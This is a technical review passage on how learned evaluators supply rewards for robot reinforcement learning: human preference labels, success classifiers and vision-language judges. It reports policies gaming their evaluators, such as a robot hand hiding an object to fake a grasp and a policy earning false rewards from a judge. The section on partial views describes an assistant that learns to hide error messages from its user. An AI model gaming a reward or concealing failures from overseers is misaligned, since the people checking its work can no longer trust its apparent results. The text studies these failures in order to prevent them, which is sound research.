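| Quadruped | 292 | 484 | 171 | 400 | 125 | 117 |
| Press button | 93.1 | 99.9 | 21.6 | 92.2 | 17.8 | 38.8 |
| Hammer | 36.6 | 46.5 | 20.0 | 41.2 | 15.7 | 1.8 |

When 20 per cent of the answers are wrong, RIME's filter recovers most of what PEBBLE loses on the button task. At 30 per cent, the filter no longer helps on the quadruped or hammer tasks. Collecting more answers then makes a large difference, but mainly in combination with the filter. Doubling the number of answers raised RIME's success on the button task from 39 to 80 per cent, but PEBBLE's only from 18 to 22 per cent. More answers don't fully make up for a very high error rate. With 45 per cent wrong, the walker scored 164 with 1,000 answers and 313 with 10,000.

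These experiments reversed answers at random. RIME's filter would not protect against a misleading camera view, because it compares each answer with the predictions of a reward model trained on the other answers. If most raters make the same mistake, the model will learn it, and RIME would then drop or reverse the correct answers because they have a high loss.

### What raters cannot see

The best-known systematic error comes from the 2017 work on human comparisons. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A single camera shows little depth, so a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. This is reward exploitation, but the error began with the raters, who preferred those clips, and the reward model accurately learned their preference.

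The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped raters judge depth. Collecting more labels from the same view would not have given raters these visual cues. OpenAI's account has no figures for how often the robot grasped properly afterwards.

Raters cannot see some qualities of a run from any angle. For example, two robots can walk in the same way while one strains its motors much harder. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty, which made their comparison of human labels with the true reward fair. But it also means that the good results for human labels come from tasks without a quality that raters would have missed. A reward model trained on these labels has no basis for penalizing effort, and such a penalty can matter on a physical robot.

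Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) left a four-legged robot out of the human trials in *ICPL* because its task was to follow random movement commands, and viewers could not easily tell from the video whether it had followed them.

The instructions for the 2017 raters include a rule for missing information. In one task, a cart balances a pendulum and can roll off the side of the screen. If one clip shows an upright pendulum and the other shows no pendulum, raters should prefer the first clip. This rewards the policy for keeping the pendulum in view, regardless of whether the off-screen pendulum is still upright.

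### What partial views do to training

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of a run. Their rater is otherwise close to ideal. After watching the images o, the rater assigns a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that could have produced them. If G(s) is the true total reward for s, the rater's estimate is

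G_obs = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

The rater's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these estimates in place of the true totals. The usual training method assumes that raters saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs and trains the policy to maximise the average estimate. Adding labels therefore only brings the policy closer to the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

The estimate for a run can be too high by an amount E⁺ or too low by an amount E⁻. Averaged over a policy's runs,

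average estimate = true average reward + average E⁺ − average E⁻

When the policy that looks best is not the best policy, it has a higher average estimate than the best policy but a lower true average, so it must have a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", although the policy need not intend to deceive. "Overjustification" is their term for giving up real reward to reduce underestimation. Their theorem states that at least one of the two must occur whenever the images depend only on what happened, with no random noise.

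In a hypothetical version of the grasping problem, a robot that really tries to grasp a cube succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A successful run is worth 1. In a failed run, the cube falls in plain view and the run is worth 0. After a successful grasp, the hand hides the cube, so the picture is the same as when the hand merely hovers in front of it. A rater who sees this picture gives a probability p that the robot is holding the cube. After a successful grasp, the robot can also turn its hand to show the cube, but the extra time reduces the value of the run to 0.7.

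| Policy | True average | Estimate by a trusting rater (p = 0.8) | Estimate by a suspicious rater (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cube | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Hover in front of it | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Grasp it and show it | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The robot learns to hover if the rater is trusting, and to waste time showing the cube if the rater is suspicious. No value of p leads to the best policy, because the rater can't tell a hidden grasp from hovering, and a real attempt sometimes fails visibly.

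In Lang and colleagues' examples, a software assistant learns to hide error messages from a trusting user and to print long logs for a suspicious one.

Building the rater's beliefs into the learning method can help, but the rater's answers may still not determine the reward. In the grasping example, the trusting rater's answers about the hidden hand depend only on the weighted average 0.8 × (value of holding) + 0.2 × (value of hovering). Values of 1 and 0 give 0.8, but so do values of 0.75 and 1, which would make hovering the better choice. No algorithm can tell these rewards apart unless answers about other clips distinguish them. In four small tests with a simulated rater, the method that used the rater's beliefs found the best policy three times, once by what the researchers consider luck, and the usual method never found it. Before using the method with real raters, researchers would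 have to find out what the raters believe about the parts they can't see.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

Even raters who see everything may not judge clips in the way the Bradley-Terry method assumes. Suppose the reward in the cube task is −1 per step until the cube is in the tray, and two clips both start 6 steps from the finish. The arm moves two steps closer in the first clip and two steps away in the second. Both clips total −2, so the usual formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

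In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the clips' regret, which is how much their decisions cost relative to the best possible ones. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

where value means the total reward still to come if the robot acts perfectly from then on. For the arm that moves closer, this is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. For the arm that moves away, it is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. With minus the regret in place of the summed reward, the formula gives a 98 per cent chance that the rater prefers the arm that moves closer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips, both with a total of −2, to make the same point.

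Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than summed reward, and that which formula was used affected how well the learned rewards performed. They left tests with deep neural networks, the kind of model used in robot training, to later work. Raters in the 2017 experiments may also have judged by more than summed reward. In the driving game Enduro, the true reward comes from passing cars, but raters tended to favour any progress towards passing one.

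If raters judge by regret but the algorithm assumes summed reward, the reward model learns something close to each action's negative regret, which is 0 for the best action and below 0 for any other. Maximising this still favours the best action in every situation. However, comparisons between equally long clips don't determine the model's zero point. If its outputs are shifted slightly upward, the best action receives a small positive reward at every step, and the policy may collect more reward by prolonging the run than by finishing the task.

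Researchers can change the formula to suit the raters or try to change how the raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies the second approach in experiments with people. A similar, earlier example is the 2017 instruction to judge only events inside the clip.

### How often people get it wrong

One volunteer in the human trials in *ICPL* appears to have made a mistake. In this method, a language model writes six reward formulas, and a separate policy trains on each in simulation. A volunteer watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst, and the language model uses these choices to write six new formulas. An appendix to the earlier version, *ICPL* (2024), lists one volunteer's choices for a humanoid meant to run as fast as possible. In the fourth round, the volunteer chose a policy with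 a true score of 6.363 over one with 6.813.

The gap is about 7 per cent. The two reward formulas had the same terms with slightly different constants, so the robots may well have run similarly. If these scores were clip totals, B-Pref's noisy teacher would make the same choice 39 per cent of the time. The volunteer may also have ranked the videos correctly, because each score is the highest that a policy reached at any check during training, while the video shows the policy at the end. In any case, the choice did little damage. The volunteer's choice in the third round had scored 6.814, and the choice in the fifth scored 6.983.

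Across five tasks, Yu and colleagues compared volunteers with a program that always chose by the true score. The program's choices improved the final score by an average of 27 per cent over the language model without feedback, and the volunteers' choices by 18 per cent. A flying robot accounts for much of both averages, because its scores are so close to zero that small changes become large percentages. Without the flying robot, the averages are about 21 and 9 per cent. Each score is also the best of five experiments, so luck could have had a large effect.

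Cheng and colleagues directly measured raters' error rate by asking five students with no background in robotics to train the one-legged hopper to do backflips. They told the students only the goal. Nearly 40 per cent of the students' answers disagreed with the hand-written backflip reward from 2017. In simulation, random errors at that rate made RIME fail on a running task. With the students' labels, however, RIME learned repeated backflips from only 100 answers and did much better than PEBBLE.

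The tasks and label counts differ, but this result suggests that many of the disagreements were not random mistakes. Some may have involved clips that were almost equally good, and others may reflect a fault in the formula, which produced a less elegant flip than human comparisons did in 2017.

*ICPL* describes a clearer case in which a rater was right to depart from a simple measure. The task was to make a humanoid jump like a real person. In the first round, one robot got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. A volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to attempt a two-legged jump but never left the floor. This choice was wrong by jump height, but in later rounds the robot learned to bend both legs and jump.

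Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the result to the best jump that the language model produced without feedback. If all 20 saw the same two videos, as the description suggests, two volunteers picked at random would agree 73 per cent of the time. This figure covers only one pair of videos, which was probably easy to judge.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on Atari games, human labels often worked only as well as 40 per cent fewer labels from a program. They listed mistakes by raters, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling as possible causes. Giving the same pairs of clips to several people would help to separate these causes, but it would not expose an error that all the raters share. If the camera's view of a grasp is blocked, people watching the same footage may all agree and all be wrong.

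## Success classifiers trained on example outcomes

Human labels are slow to collect because somebody has to look at every run. A success classifier reduces this work. It is a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs the probability that one task is complete. A person labels some example images to train the network, which then scores everything the policy does.

A success classifier trained on example outcomes is the simplest kind of learned evaluator. Researchers identified its main weakness and tried several remedies in 2018 and 2019. Those methods are now mostly of historical interest, but classifiers for single tasks are still common in work on physical robots.

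### From example images to a reward

For the cube task, a person would collect images of the cube in the tray, labelled 1, and images of other situations, labelled 0. The network learns to predict these labels by reducing the cross-entropy loss, then stays fixed while the policy trains. At each step it receives the current image s and pays the logarithm of its probability of success:

r(s) = ln p(success | s)

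The reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success, so a probability of 1 earns 0, 0.1 earns −2.3, and 0.001 earns −6.9. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore gains as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that these values often rise smoothly as the robot nears the goal, so the policy gets some credit for partial progress.

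In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021) taught a simulated Pepper, a humanoid robot, to grab a cube and lift it. In each of ten sessions, they recorded 200 images with the cube in the robot's hand and 440 with it elsewhere, for a total of 6,400. They trained six classifiers on eight of the sessions and kept one session for validation and one for testing. The classifiers averaged 98 per cent accuracy on the test images, and the best policy succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts.

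The reward was the classifier's success probability rather than its logarithm, so every step earned a positive reward and a policy that finished sooner collected less in total. Total reward was therefore a poor measure of success. With log-probabilities, each step before success earns a negative reward, so finishing sooner raises the total.

### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

The 98 per cent figure applies to images that the researchers collected in the same way as the training images. A policy that is still learning can produce very different images.

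If the failure images for the cube task come from an untrained arm that hardly ever reaches the tray, almost every image with the gripper above the tray is a success. The network can separate the two sets by the gripper's position and ignore the cube. It will do well on held-out images, because they don't show a gripper above an empty tray either. But a policy that happens to hover the gripper above the empty tray will earn nearly the maximum reward, and training will make hovering more common.

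Singh and colleagues say that how much the policy exploits the classifier depends strongly on which failure images are chosen. Ruling this out would require failure images that cover every situation the robot could reach. Nobody can collect such a set in advance, since the policy may discover failures no one has thought of.

### Using the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method called VICE that keeps retraining the classifier on what the policy does. The user supplies only examples of success. Training then repeats three steps:

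1. The current policy acts, and the program records the states it visits.
2. The classifier trains to distinguish the success examples from these states, all of which count as failures.
3. The policy trains on the updated classifier's reward.

If the policy starts to hover over an empty tray, the classifier's next update includes images of the hovering as failures. Their score falls, and the policy has to change its behavior to score well.

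This also labels the policy's real successes as failures. The method can still work because real successes appear among the user's examples as well. Suppose a kind of state makes up a share a of the examples and a share b of the policy's states. A classifier that trains on equal numbers of both should give it a probability of

a / (a + b)

For hovering, a is 0, so the probability goes to 0. For a real success with a = 0.10 and b = 0.01, the probability is 0.91. If the policy improves until b is also 0.10, the probability falls to 0.5, which is still far above the value for hovering.

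VICE allows for this decline by including the policy's own probability of choosing the action, π(a|s), in the classifier, where a now stands for the action:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

D is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the success examples. The policy's reward is

ln D − ln(1 − D) = f(s, a) − ln π(a|s)

The network learns f, which in theory converges to the log-probability of success. The other term rewards the policy for varying its actions.

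Fu and colleagues also questioned adding up log-probabilities over a run. The sum is the logarithm of a product, so maximising it means maximising the chance of success at every step. That suits a balancing task, but a cube only has to reach the tray once, so they derived another version that maximises the chance of success at least once. If the probabilities at two steps are 0.2 and 0.5, the chance of success at both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of success at least once is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. In a test with a simulated two-legged "cheetah", the policy's closest distance to its target averaged 0.97 with the at-least-once version and 2.01 with the every-step version.

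They then compared policies trained with VICE, with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a policy that moved at random, and with the true success signal, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance from the goal for the at-least-once version, averaged over five training runs.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
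|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Crawl to a point (four-legged "ant") | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push a cylinder with an arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up farther from its goal, on average, than the 3 metres at which it started. VICE did better than the fixed classifier on all three tasks. It also beat the true signal on two of them, because that signal does not reward getting closer to the goal. The evidence that VICE beat the true signal is stronger for the pushing task than for the ant, whose results with the true signal varied widely between runs.

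VICE was impractical on a physical robot because it needed too much data. It required 10,000 success images, which are easy to get from a simulator but hard for a person to collect with a camera. It also discarded each batch of runs after learning from it, so it needed millions of steps of experience, according to Singh and colleagues.

### Asking a person about selected states

Singh and colleagues reduced both requirements. Their method, VICE-RAQ, stores all experience for reuse and asks a person about a small number of states during training. It works as follows:

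1. The user supplies a few dozen images of success.
2. The policy acts, and every state goes into memory.
3. The classifier trains on the success images and on states from memory, which count as failures.
4. The policy trains on the classifier's current scores.
5. At fixed intervals, the program finds the state with the highest score since the last question and asks the user whether it shows a success. If so, the image joins the success examples. If not, nothing changes, because the state already counts as a failure.

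The 2017 work on human comparisons chose questions on which several reward models disagreed. Singh and colleagues tried a similar rule, asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, and it didn't work very well. The classifier mainly needs to avoid false positives in the states the policy is optimized to reach, which are the ones with the highest scores.

They also had to smooth the classifier's output. A neural network's output can jump abruptly from "failure" to "success", so the policy gets no reward for partial progress. They therefore trained the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, so that a mixture of 70 per cent success and 30 per cent failure gets the label 0.7. This helped greatly on two of three simulated tasks and hurt slightly on the third.

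The researchers supplied 80 success images for each of three tasks on a physical arm. The comparison included VICE without questions to the user, and a version with questions but no VICE, whose classifier learns from its initial examples and the user's answers but not from the other states the policy visits. Each success rate comes from ten test runs.

| Task | Questions | Training time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE-RAQ |
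|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed every time. Each remedy alone worked on some tasks and failed on others, while the combination succeeded on all three tasks. The user labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited.

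Results were similar in three simulated tasks, each with only 10 success images. In the door-opening task, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100 per cent success in all five training runs. Nearly every run with the fixed classifier or the true success signal failed, so VICE-RAQ's advantage again came partly from rewarding partial progress.

The questions help only if the user answers them correctly. The user judges a single image, so a hand that hides the object from the camera could fool them, as it fooled raters in 2017. Singh and colleagues also considered about 50 questions per training run a burden, and the method carries nothing over from one task to the next.

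### Why false positives do more harm

Singh and colleagues concentrated on false positives because a policy learns to reach the states that trigger them. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) tested directly whether these errors are worse than false negatives. A simulated arm had to move its hand to a target position, and the simulator could check whether it was close enough. The researchers changed a fraction of the negative rewards to positive in one set of experiments and a fraction of the positive rewards to negative in another.

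The policy still learned the task with a very high rate of false negatives. When the rate of false positives rose, performance fell sharply.

Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the policy to return to a state where the task isn't done. After a false negative, the policy can still learn from other successes that are rewarded, though it may learn more slowly or end up with a somewhat worse solution.

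The rarity of success probably matters too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are successes. If 20 per cent of failures receive a reward by mistake, there are 198 false rewards and 10 real ones. If instead 20 per cent of successes go unrewarded, 8 rewards remain, all of them real. The imbalance was smaller in this experiment because the training algorithm also relabelled some stored steps as if the arm's target had been the place it reached, which makes successes more common in the training data.

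The errors in this test were random, so no wrong position earned more reward than another. A classifier's errors are more dangerous because they can be consistent. If the classifier always scores a hand above an empty tray as a success, the policy can collect that reward every time.

Lin and colleagues took their result to its extreme with a reward that is positive only when the camera image exactly matches an image of the goal. This reward produces no false positives but a great many false negatives. They proved that if the best policy needs t steps to reach any acceptable state, and moving from one acceptable state to another takes at most d steps, then a policy that aims only for the exact goal needs at most t + d steps. With t = 20 and d = 5, the worst case is 25 steps instead of 20.

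This limit applies to a policy that has finished learning, but false negatives can prevent a policy from finishing. Exact matches almost never happen, so the method depends on relabelling stored steps to produce any rewards. On a physical arm, the basic version of the method performed much worse than training on the true reward and eventually diverged. Lin and colleagues blame the large number of negative rewards, many of them false. The method worked about as well as the true reward once they made 45 per cent of the training rewards positive and discarded steps that looked like false negatives.

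The asymmetry therefore holds only if the policy keeps finding successes that the classifier rewards. In the cube task, the asymmetry would not hold if the classifier recognised only cubes in the left half of the tray and the arm could reach only the right half. It could also fail early in training, when a policy may succeed once in hundreds of runs and needs the reward from that success to learn.

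### Labelling imagined behaviour

VICE and active questions correct a false positive only after the policy has reached it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried to find such errors before deployment. Their method, ReQueST, starts with a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The program uses it to invent short sequences of behaviour τ that maximise

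J(τ) + λ ln p(τ)

where p(τ) measures how realistic the sequence is and λ sets how much realism counts. J is one of four quantities: the predicted reward, the negative of the predicted reward, the disagreement between several reward models, or the distance from behaviour that the user has already labelled. The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward models retrain, and the program invents new sequences. Only after this does a policy use the reward.

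The sequences with the highest predicted reward are meant to expose false positives. If the reward model has a serious false positive, the program should find it much as a policy would, and the user can correct it before any robot acts on it.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in a simple navigation task, in which a point must reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The first examples showed neutral positions at the lower left and good ones farther up and to the right. From these, the reward model wrongly learned to reward moving past the goal towards the upper right corner. The first high-reward suggestions were in that corner, and labelling them "neutral" corrected the error. By the end, the model rarely classified a neutral or unsafe position as good. Models trained on real runs in the training environment still had a higher false-positive rate.

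However, the test strongly favoured ReQueST. Training runs started far from the trap and test runs started close to it, so methods that used real runs had few training examples of the trap. When training and testing started from the same place, ReQueST did no better than these methods and sometimes did worse. The false-positive result also doesn't show that the high-reward suggestions were responsible. Removing them and keeping the other three kinds did not lower the reward model's overall accuracy in this task.

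A program supplied the labels in all the experiments, none of which involved a robot arm. For manipulation from camera images, the method would need a model that can generate realistic images of situations the robot has never reached. Reddy and colleagues used images in a car-racing game, but they had to keep the generated runs close to what was plausible under the environment model, or the results became incomprehensible.

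### Task-specific classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems for physical robots use simpler classifiers than VICE and rely more on people to guide the policy. Much of this work builds on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator first steers the robot through the task about ten times and presses a button when the task is complete. This typically gives 200 success images and 1,000 failure images in about five minutes. A small image network already trained on ordinary photographs extracts features, and two added layers learn to classify them as success or failure. If the classifier makes obvious mistakes, the operator collects more images of those cases.

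The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks. The operator also provides 20 to 30 demonstrations and takes over during training when the robot gets stuck.

Luo and colleagues report accuracies for ten classifiers, ranging from 95 per cent for installing a solid-state drive to 99 per cent for passing an object between two arms. A person, rather than a classifier, labelled the outcome of each run in a task where the robot whips a block out of a Jenga tower. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test runs on nearly every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

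The accuracy figures don't separate false positives from false negatives. Suppose the evaluation images have the same mix of successes and failures as the training images, and a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy makes 60 errors on 1,200 of them. If all 60 are false positives, 6 per cent of failures earn a reward and balanced accuracy is 0.97. If all 60 are false negatives, the classifier misses 30 per cent of successes and balanced accuracy is only 0.85. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the classifier with false positives could still be the worse one to use as a reward for training.

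The policies' perfect scores show that the classifiers were good enough in this set-up, probably in part because demonstrations and corrections keep the robot near behaviour that the classifier has seen. When Luo and colleagues trained policies without either on three tasks, none ever succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success rates were 48 per cent for inserting a memory card, 0 per cent for assembling a car dashboard and 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan. These tests show how much the policy depends on human help, but they don't isolate the effect of classifier errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that accuracy on existing recordings doesn't guarantee reliability once a policy starts to optimise the reward.

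Later systems add protection against false positives. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trains robots for assembly work, such as fitting a tray in a data centre computer, and gives a reward of 1 only if the classifier's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. This threshold produces fewer false positives than a threshold of 0.5, but more false negatives.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a classifier that makes errors when the lighting changes. The system gives a reward if a person confirms success or if the classifier's score stays above a high threshold for several frames in a row. Requiring several frames filters out isolated errors but not persistent ones, such as those caused by a shadow that lasts for the whole run, so the classifier also has to keep learning.

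Each image that a person confirms becomes a success example. All other images count as provisional failures, even if the classifier has just rewarded them, so the classifier can't add its own false positives to the success examples. An updated classifier replaces the old one only if its balanced accuracy on held-out images is high enough. Across six tasks on two kinds of robot arm, the updated classifiers agreed again with the human confirmations after each lighting change, while a fixed classifier continued to agree poorly.

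As in VICE, some real successes enter the training data as failures. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect with

P(confirmed | image) = q(image) × P(success | image)

where q is the chance that a person confirms a real success. If q is the same everywhere, the classifier still ranks images correctly. But suppose people confirm 80 per cent of successes in good light and 30 per cent in dim light. A dim image with a 0.9 chance of success then gets a score of 0.27, while a bright one with a 0.5 chance gets 0.40. The researchers checked the classifier against the confirmations and not against an independent record of success, so their test can't reveal this kind of error.

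Some researchers still prefer to have a person label every run. *SLOPE* (2026) identifies trained classifiers and manual labels as the two common sources of success signals on physical robots. It follows HIL-SERL's training process but has an operator verify success.

Each of these classifiers works for only one task, so a new task requires new images and more training. *Robometer* uses a single model to detect success across many tasks. In the *CriticHack* experiments, however, policies trained with such general judges, which were kept fixed, produced more successes but also more wrong-object failures.

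## General vision-language models as judges

Unlike a success classifier, a general vision-language model (VLM) may need only a written description of the task to judge a run, because it has already learned how images relate to words from very large collections of both. Researchers have obtained rewards from VLMs by measuring how closely an image matches a description, asking whether the robot has finished the task, or asking which of two images is better.

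### Measuring similarity

CLIP, a VLM from 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart, so CLIP can measure how well a sentence fits a picture.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this measurement as a reward. Their method is called VLM-RM. The user writes one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". CLIP receives a rendered image of each simulator state, and the policy earns the cosine similarity

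r(s) = (x · g) / (‖x‖ ‖g‖)

where x is the embedding of the image of state s, g is the embedding of the sentence, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The reward is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers in each embedding, x = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1 and give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

Some of this similarity has nothing to do with the task, since any picture of the robot partly matches a sentence about a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction, which uses a second sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", to describe the neutral state. After scaling all embeddings to length 1, they compute

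r(s) = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)x − g‖²

where p is the point nearest to x on the straight line through the embeddings of the two sentences. With α = 0, the formula gives the cosine similarity again. With α = 1, only the image's position along that line counts. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

Without the correction, VLM-RM taught a simulated humanoid five of eight poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. A run counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it, and each of these five policies succeeded in all 100 test runs. The success rate was 64 per cent for hands on hips and 0 for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. One of the researchers judged all the runs, so the figures may be biased.

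Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The robot may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round.

More realistic textures in the simulation raised the success rate at kneeling from 36 to 91 per cent, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100 per cent. Model size had an even larger effect. Of four versions of CLIP, only the largest produced a policy that could kneel, and it succeeded 100 per cent of the time. The reward's agreement with human labels improved gradually with model size, so researchers would not have predicted the jump from 0 to 100 per cent by measuring it.

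RoboCLIP, also from 2023, compares a video of the robot's run with a video demonstration. The reward is the dot product of the two videos' embeddings, computed by a model trained on narrated instructional clips, and the policy receives it once, at the end of the run. According to Rocamonde and colleagues, RoboCLIP worked on robot tasks when it had a video demonstration but achieved only basic results with text descriptions.

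*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) later tested RoboCLIP on four simulated Meta-World tasks. RoboCLIP gave successful demonstrations of the same task scores that differed by up to a factor of 1,000. The researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, but the policies still learned none of the tasks.

### Asking whether the task is done

Success VQA (2023) is a version of the VLM Flamingo, fine-tuned to answer whether a video shows the robot accomplishing its task. Each answer can be used directly as a reward of 1 or 0. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that the Success VQA paper did not train policies with these rewards, which left open how well the model would hold up against a policy that learns to exploit its errors.

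Newer VLMs can judge whether a robot has completed its task without being fine-tuned to do so. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) gave GPT-4o a series of frames and the task description, and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering yes or no. They later renamed their system WorldGym.

When tested as a judge on recordings with known outcomes, GPT-4o recognised 95 per cent of the successful runs from LIBERO-Object, where the simulator determined success, and 81 per cent of those from RT-1, a collection of real-robot recordings with success labels. Its false-positive rate was very low on both. The choice of frames greatly affected its accuracy, which ranged from 59 to 83 per cent across four sets of LIBERO tasks when it saw only the first and last frames.

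The prompt has a weakness that these figures may not show. Because the video is low-resolution, Quevedo and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to ignore which object is which when necessary. In their example, putting any object in the basket counts as success, whichever object the task names. A judge that follows this instruction will accept failures in which the robot used the wrong object.

A VLM can also return a progress score. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives the model a run's frames in random order and has it estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each. Shuffling the frames keeps the model from just giving later frames higher percentages. In Gumbsch and colleagues' version, the model also receives a demonstration with known percentages, and its estimate for the run's final frame becomes the reward.

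### Asking which image is better

RL-VLM-F (2024) replaces the human rater in the 2017 comparison method with a VLM. The VLM receives two images and the goal, and picks the image that better fits the goal. A separate reward model learns from many of these preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would from human ones, and then gives each new image a numerical reward. Liang and colleagues count it among the early methods that derived rewards from pretrained models.

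Like a human rater, a VLM can pick the better of two failed attempts. The reward model can score every step without querying the VLM again, but it also learns the VLM's systematic errors, just as the 2017 reward model learned the mistake of raters who could not judge depth.

Later systems have used VLM preferences for other purposes. Gumbsch and colleagues' SENSEI (2025) uses them to guide a robot's exploration when it has no particular task. In SENSEI, prompts that a VLM wrote after seeing initial screenshots could produce better rewards than prompts written by people. However, none of the methods in their own experiments learned from preferences, so the results don't show whether comparisons would have prevented the false positives described below.

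### A rising reward without success

Gumbsch and colleagues began with a plain yes-or-no judge in the Meta-World task of picking up a nut and placing it on a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, received the video so far and the task description. It returned 1 or 0 at every step, which was the policy's only reward.

The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task in five training runs. The judge often reported success too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the nut, and the policy learned to collect these false rewards.

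The judge's errors on demonstrations show that even a low false-positive rate can cause this. The researchers cut three demonstrations into clips that began at the start but ended at different steps. The judge passed 5.3 per cent of the clips that showed an unfinished task and only 0.6 per cent of those that showed a finished one. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. At that false-positive rate, a failed run of 100 steps would earn about five rewards.

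### Optimising the instruction on demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's parameters alone and rewrites its instruction before training starts. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a few demonstrations and marks the steps at which the task is complete. The simulated tasks used three demonstrations each.
2. The program makes one clip for each step of a demonstration, running from the start to that step.
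3. A second VLM receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, the judge's error rates and five examples of its mistakes. It writes a new instruction.
4. The judge scores all the clips with the new instruction, which replaces the old one if the result is better.

The program repeats the last two steps 100 times. It measures each instruction by

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

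This gives false positives far more weight than false negatives. Rejecting one more percentage point of the unfinished clips raises the score as much as accepting all of the finished clips instead of none. But an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers from one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times for each task, with different starting points and two sizes of VLM as the writer, and keep the best result.

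The table shows the judge's performance on the demonstration clips before and after optimisation. The balanced accuracies follow from the two error rates.

| Task | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put nut on peg (Meta-World) | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.71 |
| Put can in container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.84 |
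| Put square nut on peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% | 0.66 → 0.53 |

All four false-positive rates end at zero, but they were measured on the same clips the program used to choose the instructions. The demonstrations are also all successful, so the only failures among the clips are unfinished attempts, and none shows a robot dropping the can or picking up the wrong object.

Policy training is a stronger test. For the can and the square nut, policies trained with the optimised instructions succeeded more often than those trained with the original ones, even though the judge's balanced accuracy had fallen. Selecting instructions by balanced accuracy would therefore have produced the worse reward in both cases. This fits the earlier finding that false positives harm a policy more than false negatives.

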